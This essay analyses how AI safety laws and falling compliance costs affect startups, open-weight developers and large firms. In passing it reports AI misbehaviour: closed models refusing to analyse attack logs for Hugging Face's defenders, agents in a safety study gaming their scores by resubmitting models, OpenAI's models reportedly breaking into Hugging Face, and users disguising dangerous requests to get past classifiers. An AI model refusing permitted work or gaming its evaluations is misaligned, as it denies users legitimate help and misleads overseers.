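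Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated test may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company can serve a million customers after downloading a model once. But large firms also lead in actual use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, DeepSeek handled 31.1% of the text processed by leading open models in January 2026, and the phone maker Xiaomi handled 27.2%.

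Black Forest Labs, a startup, is the main exception. Hugging Face lists 38,823 derivatives of its models (new models made by adapting existing ones), five more than for Meta's main account. Qwen has 134,553.

### The Little Tech campaign

The best-known campaign on behalf of small developers comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) defined Little Tech as "tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents". By September 2025 the definition had widened, and *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) described Little Tech as "including startups and open-source developers". Perault and Ramaswamy presumably meant small open-source developers, but the phrase has no size limit, and the most popular open-weight developers are Alibaba and Meta.

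Perault and Ramaswamy give two reasons why state AI laws are hard on Little Tech. Many startups have no general counsel or head of policy, so they must take people off product work to do the paperwork. And a developer that publishes weights can't keep its model out of a state, because users can easily get around a license that forbids use in, say, New York.

The first reason concerns size, so it applies equally to a startup with a closed model, although that startup can at least turn away customers in New York. Meta is equally subject to the second, which concerns openness, but it has plenty of lawyers. Only small open developers have both problems, and they make few of the models people download.

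Perault and Ramaswamy also wrote that, under the state proposals of the time, "every open source AI model developer would be compelled to comply". That was not true of New York's RAISE Act, one of their main examples, which then exempted developers below a $100 million spending threshold.

The firm's proposals on thresholds leave unclear how large a company can be and still count as Little Tech. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) preferred revenue to compute or training cost, and the three state laws now include a revenue test. But they thought that even a $100 billion threshold, from a Texas proposal, would probably still separate Little Tech from larger providers. OpenAI and Anthropic earned far less than that in 2025, so both would have counted as Little Tech.

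In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller and Perault object to California's $500 million revenue threshold. They complain that it would put a company that reached that annual rate of sales in about 15 months, with few employees, in the same class as Google. Growing that fast without a compliance department is a real difficulty. But such a company is large by most people's standards, and if the full set of duties cost $5 million a year, as in the earlier example, it would take 1% of the company's revenue.

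Appenzeller is more persuasive about ordinary startups, saying that some have seven employees, mostly with doctorates in computer science, and that writing an impact report is a major interruption for them. This fits the evidence on fixed costs, though product rules are much more likely than the frontier laws to apply to such a firm.

Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the outcome. It manages over $90 billion, according to Not Boring's *a16z*, and has invested in developers of open and closed models, including Mistral, Black Forest Labs, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. Marc Andreessen joined Meta's board in 2008. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical survey of the firm's investments, reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund.

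The campaign has little data on what the laws cost. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain that judges weighing the costs and benefits of a state law almost never have the data to do it well. The firm's own claims have the same weakness because they rely largely on what its partners hear in board meetings.

### The open-weight letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published an open letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models. More than 270 organizations had signed it by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organizing it. The release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some officials were reportedly considering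 banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

The signatories say that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model from scratch. They also expect open weights to increase competition and reduce dependence on any one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

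The signatories range from Amazon, Google and Meta to small startups and EleutherAI. No university signed, and neither did Ai2, although the letter says universities would be among those to benefit.

Most of the large signatories would gain commercially from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The State of AI, a minor outlet, points out that thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than a few closed providers. Microsoft rents out computers for both open and closed models. Several smaller signatories, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, charge customers for running open models, and investors such as a16z and Y Combinator own shares in startups that use them.

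Google and OpenAI signed a few days late even though they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign. It would benefit if the law kept cheap open-weight competitors off the market.

In a statement published by Anthropic on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while preparing a defense would take years. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and a full exemption for less capable ones, such as those from startups and academia.

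Some recent evidence supports the signatories' view of defense. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial closed models, but they refused for security reasons, so it used open models on its own computers. This is a good argument for letting defenders have capable models, but it concerns hacking and doesn't address Amodei's point about biology.

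The letter is a stronger argument against banning open weights than against the safety laws that states have passed. Those laws allow open releases, and the signatories support rigorous evaluation and adversarial testing, which are the main expenses the laws create for developers.

### How startups depend on large open releases

The signatories are right that many startups depend on open models, and most of those models come from large companies. In the a16z discussion, Appenzeller says the average startup in the firm's portfolio that develops a model adapts an open one, for example to understand legal texts, rather than training from scratch. Nous Research built some of its models on Llama. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026.

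Suppose Startup S, which has revenue of $3 million, wants a model with 70 billion weights that is good at reading contracts. Training one from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $9 million in chip rental at the prices used earlier. Fine-tuning a downloaded model of the same size on a billion tokens would cost about $600. Startup S can afford only the fine-tuning.

A safety duty on Meta or Alibaba can hurt startups that the duty doesn't apply to. An extra $5 million per release would hardly matter to a company of that size, but a duty that made it stop publishing weights would cut startups off from its future models. They would keep the models they had already downloaded, so the harm would grow as those models became outdated.

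Dependence also has risks unrelated to regulation, because a company that gives models away for strategic reasons can stop when its strategy changes. Startups have begun to spread this risk. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models* reports that Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Perplexity and others have joined Nvidia in a coalition that shares data, expertise and computing power to build open models. They still rely on a large company, though Nvidia profits when other people run models.

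### Exempting the wrong group

Confusing openness with smallness leads to two opposite mistakes in drafting a law:

| Developer | If the law exempts open releases | If the law exempts small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Large and open | Exempt | Covered, possibly by duties it can't perform |
| Small and open | Exempt | Exempt |
| Large and closed | Covered | Covered |
| Small and closed | Covered | Exempt |

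Suppose a law requires $300,000 of documentation and testing a year but exempts anyone who publishes weights. Alibaba saves about 0.0002% of its revenue. Startup S, which keeps its weights private because selling access is its only income, still pays 10% of its revenue. The exemption helps the company that needs it less, and S has to compete with a free model whose maker has lower compliance costs.

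The EU's open-source exemption has a milder version of this problem. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, which has an open license, on about 36 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold for systemic risk, so Alibaba probably doesn't have to write technical documentation for the model. A European startup that trained a closed model with a tenth of the compute would have to. There is a reason to exempt open models, since outsiders can study the published weights, but the exemption doesn't depend on the developer's size.

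The opposite mistake is to assume that exempting small developers also protects open models. A law might require every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to monitor the use of its models and withdraw any that prove dangerous. S is exempt, but Nvidia isn't, and it can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies of Nemotron. If Nvidia responds by keeping its next model closed, S will have no new model to build on, even though the law places no duties on it.

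Lawmakers can avoid both mistakes by deciding separately how much work a developer must do and what kind. They can reasonably base the amount of paperwork and the level of fees and fines on the developer's size. The kind of duty should depend more on how the developer releases its models, in line with Slater's principle of knowledge and control. Nvidia would then pay for thorough tests before a release, while S would monitor its own customers and fill in simpler forms.

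A small developer with an unusually dangerous model would still need separate treatment, such as a capability trigger.

### Universities and nonprofit laboratories

Universities get separate exemptions that depend on what they do with a model. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to a model developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university group can therefore train a model and publish papers about it without meeting the act's duties.

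The research exemption becomes doubtful when the group publishes the weights for anyone to use, because the act's preamble lists direct download as a way of placing a model on the market. The university could argue that a free release isn't a commercial activity, but it may need a lawyer to do so. A license that allows only research would strengthen its position, but the Commission doesn't accept such a license as open source. If the research exemption failed, the university would therefore also lose the lighter duties for open models.

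New York's RAISE Act excludes accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. The exclusion has had little practical effect so far, because no university is known to have trained a model above the act's compute threshold. It also wouldn't cover Ai2 or EleutherAI, which do similar research but aren't universities, or a company that a professor starts to sell their research results.

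The Swiss model Apertus is an example of what public institutions can build. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. This took as much compute as the smaller Llama example, so the model falls between the EU's two thresholds. Because Apertus has an open license, its developers' main duties under the act are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

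The Apertus team published both kinds of document. It also went further than many companies do by removing text it had already collected from websites whose owners later barred AI developers. Apertus shows that a large academic project can meet the EU's lighter duties. Roughly a hundred people contributed, but there is no separate public figure for the time they spent on compliance, so the project doesn't show how much time a group of five would need.

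Getting enough chips was probably a much bigger obstacle than the law. Renting them commercially would have cost around $9 million. The team could use a public supercomputer instead, but most university groups don't have one.

A successor to Apertus could easily face heavier duties. Training a model of the same size on 24 trillion tokens would take just over 10^25 operations, enough to require its developers to assess and mitigate risks and report incidents. The Future Society's estimates for a similar set of duties suggest these would cost around €1 million, more than many research grants.

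Ai2 is further from that threshold. Its largest OLMo models have 32 billion weights and took a little over 10^24 operations to train. Ai2 publishes its training data along with the weights, so summarizing the data should take little extra work. Storing everything it publishes is a separate expense. Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes) and lifting the usual limits on download speed. Because Ai2 relies on Hugging Face, a law that required hosting websites to vet every model or every user could affect Ai2 even if the law exempted nonprofits.

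### What research would lose

Far more researchers use open models than build them, so the largest burden on universities could come from duties on other developers. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for language models used in the research itself, excluding those only mentioned or used to polish the text. Software made these distinctions with about 90% accuracy, so the results are approximate.

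In the first half of 2026, 44% of papers that relied on a single family of models chose an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, often to compare them, 87% included at least one open-weight family. In total, about 32,400 papers used open-weight models.

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal workings and keep a copy of the exact version they used, so that others can repeat the experiment years later. With a closed model, they depend on the provider to keep the old version running. A university that had to switch to a closed model would also pay for every request. But Dunivin warns against reading the rise of open weights as a turn toward open science, since many developers publish the weights and keep the training data secret.

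Which researchers would lose most depends on which open models disappeared. Among papers that used only one model family and had no visible link to China, Dunivin estimates that 9.2% used a Chinese open model in 2026 and 18.5% used another open model. For papers from Chinese institutions, the shares were 37.1% and 15%. If researchers didn't replace one kind with the other, rules that discouraged American and European companies from publishing weights would affect about twice as many papers outside China as a ban on Chinese models. But many researchers would probably switch to Chinese models, which would reduce the harm to research but increase its reliance on Chinese developers.

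So far there is little sign that safety laws have caused such a loss. Appenzeller says fear of liability is partly why American open models have fallen behind, but gives no figures. Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, the month before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Lambert and Brand date the drop to the release of Llama 4, and Chinese models were improving quickly at the time. OpenAI and Nvidia have since released popular open models, and both Meta and Nvidia published new ones in the summer of 2026, after SB 53 took effect.

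## Whether cheaper safety techniques help entrants or incumbents

Several kinds of safety work have become much cheaper since 2025. Whether this narrows the gap between small and large developers depends on which costs fall. Suppose a startup with revenue of $3 million and an incumbent with $3 billion each pay a fixed $300,000 a year for compliance, plus a usage cost of one cent per dollar of sales. A third developer publishes its weights, runs no service and earns $3 million a year from consulting. It pays the fixed cost but no usage cost.

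| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Startup S | Incumbent L | Open-weight developer W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 11% | 1.01% | 10% |
| Fixed cost falls by $200,000 | 4.3% | 1.003% | 3.3% |
| Cost per dollar of sales falls by half | 10.5% | 0.51% | 10% |

Cutting a firm's fixed cost by an amount a saves it a/R of its revenue R, which is 6.7% for S and W and 0.007% for L. Halving the cost per sale saves S and L the same half a percent of revenue, so the gap between them stays at 10 percentage points.

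W never paid to supervise its users, so it gains nothing from a technique that works only inside a service. It also loses an advantage over its closed competitors, which can now supervise their users for less.

### How a saving can disappear

Regulators may require more safety work once it becomes cheaper. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and the law requires three a year. The price then falls to $20,000, and legislators respond by requiring twenty. S's annual cost rises from $300,000 to $400,000, or from 10% to 13.3% of its revenue. The public gets far more testing for the money, but S is worse off than before the price fell.

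An article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that cheaper legal tasks similarly need not make an American lawsuit cheaper, because each side uses the saving to try to outwork its opponent. Digital documents could have made evidence cheaper to search, but litigators took advantage of the increased number of documents. Safety work also has opponents, and if attackers use AI too, a developer may need more testing each year to maintain the same level of protection.

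A technique that is cheaper to use can also be expensive to adopt. If a new method halves the cost per sale but costs $100,000 to set up, L recovers the money in less than three days, while S, which saves only $15,000 a year, needs almost seven years. The set-up may also require private data, specialists or access to a leading model, which L is more likely to have. Such a technique replaces variable costs with fixed costs, which burden small firms most.

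### Screening what goes into and out of a model

Anthropic's classifiers show how far the cost per query can fall. These models read a conversation and block it if the user seems to be getting help with, for example, a chemical weapon. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version adds roughly 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

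Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain where the saving came from. They began by making the system about 50% more expensive. People had learned to disguise dangerous requests as riddles or scatter them through computer code, so the new classifier reads each answer together with the question. They then put another classifier in front of it that costs a third as much. The cheap one reads everything and passes on about 10% of the traffic. If the expensive classifier costs 1 per conversation, the average cost is

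1/3 + (0.1 × 1) = 0.43

Newer models and more efficient software brought the cost reduction to a factor of 5.4. The last big saving came from probes, which are simple calculations on signals that the main model already produces as it writes. They cut the cost by another factor of eight, bringing the total reduction to a factor of more than 40. Multiplying 23.7% by 1.5 and dividing by 40 gives 0.9%, close to the 1% that Anthropic reports. The comparison is rough because the two overheads come from different main models.

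If S and L each spend 20% of their revenue on the computers that serve their customers, the old classifiers would cost either firm 4.7% of revenue and the new ones 0.2%. S would save about $136,000 a year and L about $136 million.

But developing the new system had a large fixed cost. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, which comes to $255,000 at $150 an hour. L would recover that in less than a day, while S would take almost two years. S could reasonably test less, since a tool for reading contracts attracts few people looking for weapons advice.

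Another developer could generate much of the training data as Anthropic does, from a written list of rules. But Cunningham and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of past attacks to tune the cheap classifier, and they tested the final system on live traffic. They built their classifiers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an internal model. A newcomer would have to use public conversations and an open-weight model instead, and might get a worse result.

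Access to the main model's internal signals matters more. A startup that runs downloaded weights on its own computers can read those signals and train a probe. One that buys access to a closed model can't, but it doesn't need to, because the provider does the screening. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports a method that adds only as much computing as one extra layer of the main model, which would be about 1.25% in a model with 80 layers. It detected slightly more than a separate classifier with an overhead of about 25%, though Anthropic cautions that nobody had yet attacked this version. A method that needs so little computing would suit a small company hosting an open model. A developer that releases its weights could publish a probe with them, but it couldn't make anyone use it.

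### Free safety models and test suites

Free tools cut the fixed cost of safety work. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a policy the user writes. A company can change the policy without retraining the models. The license allows commercial use, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page.

The usual alternative is to train a classifier on tens of thousands of labeled examples. If labeling takes two minutes per example at $50 an hour, 20,000 examples cost about $33,000. Avoiding that expense saves S 1.1% of its revenue and L 0.001%.

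The free model is also cheap to run. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page listed the smaller version at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens in April 2026. Suppose S checks a million conversations a year, and each check uses 3,000 input tokens, including the policy, and 300 output tokens. S would pay $225 a year for input and $90 for output. Checking every message separately might cost ten times as much, which is still only about 0.1% of S's revenue. OpenAI has spent far more on its own services, where safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some launches, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*.

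The free models come close to OpenAI's internal system. On ToxicChat, a public test of spotting abusive messages, the smaller model scored 79.9% and the internal system 81.3%, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. But OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the free models can be slow. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was right only 46.3% of the time on an internal OpenAI test with several policies, though GPT-5 scored lower, at 43.2%. S would still need someone to write a clear policy and review the mistakes. These scores are also little evidence of how well the models handle biological or cyber risks, which are the main concern of the frontier laws.

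Large companies pay for some of the shared tools. Maginative describes ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed in February 2025 to build moderation software, policy templates and test data that smaller platforms can use. This is the opposite of raising rivals' costs, although the founders may also want to protect the industry's reputation.

Free tests also exist for many common faults. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes Petri, a free, open-source tool in which one AI model plays a difficult user over several turns to see whether another misbehaves. A company using Petri still has to pay for the models that play the user and judge the results. In 2025, however, François and colleagues found few safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound. A startup with a Polish voice assistant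 might therefore have to write its own tests, while one with an English chatbot can download hundreds of questions.

### Safety research by AI agents

AI agents can now do some of the research that makes a model safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion weights, with five agents assigned to each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked its score and tried again.

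The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test that the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The humans had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison therefore exaggerates the agents' skill, but it is a fair guide to what a small firm could get for its money.

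Five agents working for 48 hours add up to 240 hours:

| Who does the work | Cost per hour | Cost of 240 hours | Share of S's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the August 2026 study | $4 | $960 | 0.03% |
| Agents in an earlier Anthropic study | $22 | $5,280 | 0.2% |
| Human researchers | $150 | $36,000 | 1.2% |

The $4 covers only the use of Claude. Renting five chips for the whole time would add about $480 at $2 an hour. The $22 comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which reports a cost of about $18,000 for 800 hours on a different problem, including the cost of training models. Even at the higher rate, fixing ten faults would cost S $52,800 instead of $360,000. The saving is about 10% of S's revenue and 0.01% of L's. S would probably never have spent $360,000 on this, so the lower cost would make its product safer rather than reduce its spending.

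W can benefit as much as S, because the improvement is in the weights and so is included in every copy. Someone determined to remove it could probably do so with further training. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and almost three-quarters of the agents' methods drew on text the small model had written itself. A university group could therefore use the technique without private data or a large budget.

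A small developer would still need a leading model to run the agents. Anthropic sells access to Claude Opus 4.8, but a small developer can't control the price or whether Anthropic will sell access to the next model. A large developer can also use the technique on models nobody else has. A companion post by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes how Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The result scored 65% on their alignment measure, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training.

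The winning method in that experiment used only about 2,400 training examples, while Meta used over 1.4 million human judgments for Llama 2-Chat. At two minutes each and $50 an hour, 1.4 million judgments would cost $2.3 million and 2,400 would cost $4,000. The experiment measured only ten faults, and the early model had already had some safety training, so the result doesn't show that $4,000 is enough to make a model safe. But if small data sets are enough for other faults too, one of the largest fixed costs of safety training will almost disappear.

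A small firm also has to watch for side effects. The small models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Customers might notice drops of that size, but the study's check didn't reject these methods because its sample was too small to tell such drops from chance. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck.

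Checking the agents' work may become the main expense. The agents could improve only what people already knew how to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that on problems without such measures, automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. A large developer can pay specialists to look for these errors, but a small one may have nobody who can tell a good safety argument from one that only looks good. Cheaper agents don't provide that expertise.

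### Automated compliance

The legal and administrative work could get cheaper too. O'Keefe and Frazier call this automated compliance. They expect AI agents to take over more and more of the compliance work that people do at a computer, but they also list costs that would remain:

| Duty | What AI could do | What would still cost money or time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep up with the law and report to officials | Track new rules, turn them into company procedures, file reports and answer letters | Deciding what to do when a rule is unclear |
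| Test the model | Run standard tests and simulate attacks | Human attackers, where the law or the risk calls for them |
| Protect the weights | Much of the cybersecurity | Guards, secure hardware and protection of key staff |
| Train employees | Design and teach the course | The employees' time |
| Wait before release | Nothing | The whole delay |

Most of the work in the middle column is a fixed cost, so S would gain far more than L as a share of revenue. But some of the remaining costs are also hard on a small firm. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule barring developers from distributing the weights of their most advanced models for six months. A startup that spends $250,000 a month and has no other product would need $1.5 million to cover the delay, however good its software is.

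Marino and Lane describe what a fully automatic compliance system would have to do. An "Inspector" program would continuously check an AI product against the law, and a "Mechanic" program would fix any problems the Inspector found, for example by removing faulty training data. They expect lower compliance costs to remove a barrier to entry and increase competition.

But the Inspector needs complete and current information about the product, some of which may belong to other companies. L trains its own models and has the records, while S may have downloaded a model whose developer never published the training data. Marino and Lane say that the problem of confirming information from outsiders, especially when it is confidential, remains unsolved. If the Inspector wrongly approves a product, the firm could be fined. Automation could therefore work best for companies that control their whole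 supply chain, unless the law makes suppliers share the information their customers need.

### Delaying a rule until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", clauses that would let some laws take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that either make an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halve the cost of doing so.

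Developers now depend heavily on human experts to test for this ability, which a large firm can manage but a smaller one may be unable to afford. Under the sample text, the law would start one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated test existed. The test would have to be available to every covered firm on fair terms, cost no more than $10,000 per model, explain its result clearly enough for a person to review, and have error rates of at most 1% in each direction. (All these figures are placeholders for legislators to change.)

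For a developer that spent $10 million on computing, a $10,000 test adds 0.1% to that cost, while an outside evaluation at the Future Society's estimated price would add very roughly 1% to 4%. The $10,000 test would also remove the main cost objection to laws based on a model's abilities, and it could apply to developers of every size.

The error rates are harder to meet than they look. If five of 1,000 tested models were dangerous, a test with a 1% error rate would catch nearly all five but also flag about ten harmless ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. While experts check a flagged model, L can sell other products, but a startup with one model may have nothing else to sell. Officials would also struggle to confirm how often the test misses dangerous models. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of them, they would have to try it on about 300 models known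 to be dangerous without a single miss. That many probably won't exist, and probably no one should build them. But the sample text leaves the decision to the Secretary's reasonable discretion, so officials might accept weaker evidence.

The greatest risk is that a dangerous ability arrives before the tool that makes compliance cheap, a possibility O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so if a good test arrived a year after the ability it was meant to detect, people could have downloaded a dangerous model by the time the law took effect. A trigger is therefore better suited to duties whose delay would do little harm, such as detailed reporting, than to the duty in the pathogen example.

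O'Keefe and Frazier warn that if only a few vendors sell approved tools, those vendors could charge high prices, and the richest firms would get most of the benefit. They suggest starting such a scheme only when several vendors qualify, and subsidizing the tool for small laboratories. They also suggest that courts or regulators could presume that a firm using an approved tool properly has obeyed the law, unless someone proves otherwise. This would especially help startups without lawyers.

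### Could compliance costs approach zero?

In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), the law professor Paul Ohm predicts that AI will make compliance so cheap that people should treat most regulations as having no compliance burden. He expects startups to benefit as well as large companies, because new consultancies would use AI to sell compliance help at low prices. He reviews the duties in the EU AI Act and concludes that AI can do all or part of the work for each, such as summarizing the law, documenting data and making training videos for staff.

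This claim is narrower than it sounds because Ohm's definition of compliance burden covers paperwork, analysis and coordination but excludes the cost of changing a product or a company's behavior to meet the rule. If a law requires developers to make their models refuse certain requests, a startup has to pay for both the retraining and the paperwork, but only the paperwork counts as a compliance burden.

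The 2021 European study estimated a cost of €29,277 a year for one high-risk system, including €10,977 for hours spent on tasks such as records and data checks. If AI did 90% of that work for almost nothing, the total would fall by a third, to about €19,400. AI may also reduce the remaining costs, mostly staff time and security testing, but the total wouldn't approach zero unless AI replaced nearly all of that work too.

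Ohm accepts that some costs will remain. Running the agents costs money, compliance with ambiguous rules will be hard to automate, and some laws require human interaction, such as a board reviewing a decision or a company consulting its users. O'Keefe and Frazier expect these remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does. They also point out that legislators have to decide what to do in the meantime. Even if compliance becomes nearly free in a few years, a startup that must comply this year has to pay what it costs now.

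One of Ohm's examples shows how cheap automation can create new work. The nonprofit LAION published a list of web addresses for billions of images, which other developers used to train image generators. European copyright law allows this kind of data collection for many purposes unless the owner has opted out in a "machine readable" way. Many experts had assumed this meant a standard file written for web crawlers. Ohm recounts that a trial court in Hamburg accepted that ordinary terms of service could be enough, because language models can now read them.

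On that view, a developer would have to check the terms of every site it collects from. Reading 10,000 tokens of terms on each of 10 million sites would cost $7,500 at the input price of OpenAI's small safety model. That is 0.25% of S's revenue and almost nothing for L. Developers could afford this duty only by using AI, though the duty might not have existed without AI. Ohm warns more generally that legislators could start writing rules too complicated for people to understand, knowing that software will deal with them.

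### Evidence on who gains

Anthropic measured its own computing costs, and Chen and colleagues measured how models behaved. Neither compared what small and large firms spent before and after adopting a technique, or checked whether more startups entered the market.

Large firms may be adopting automation sooner, which could give them an advantage. Ohm cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The GDPR raised data costs less for large firms than for small ones, and better compliance software is one likely reason. That software could have helped small firms too, but they may not have had staff with time to install it.

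Theory gives only a partial answer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing companies, each of which can pay for extra safety training. If the provider adds nothing beyond its basic safety work, the total safety training behind each company's product is proportional to

(1/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a unit of safety data and β measures how quickly accidents fall as the data grow. If β is 1 and the price halves, the amount of safety data rises by 41%, and its total cost falls by 29% rather than 50%. Companies thus use part of the saving to make their products safer, even if no regulator tells them to.

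In the same model, the provider's safety work helps all of its customers, so a provider with enough customers may invest so much in safety that they don't need to add any of their own. That would favor startups that buy access to a closed model over those that run their own. But Tsoy assumes that the competing companies are identical and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model can't be used to tell whether S or L would gain more. In the model, a strict minimum standard lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

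Tsoy finds that subsidies can raise both safety spending and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. Who benefits would depend on how the subsidies are designed. If a government paid half of every firm's cost per sale, L would receive $15 million and S would receive $15,000, while W would receive nothing because it has no service to subsidize. If the government instead gave each firm a free evaluation worth $100,000, S would save 3.3% of its revenue, L would save 0.003%, and W would save as much as S.
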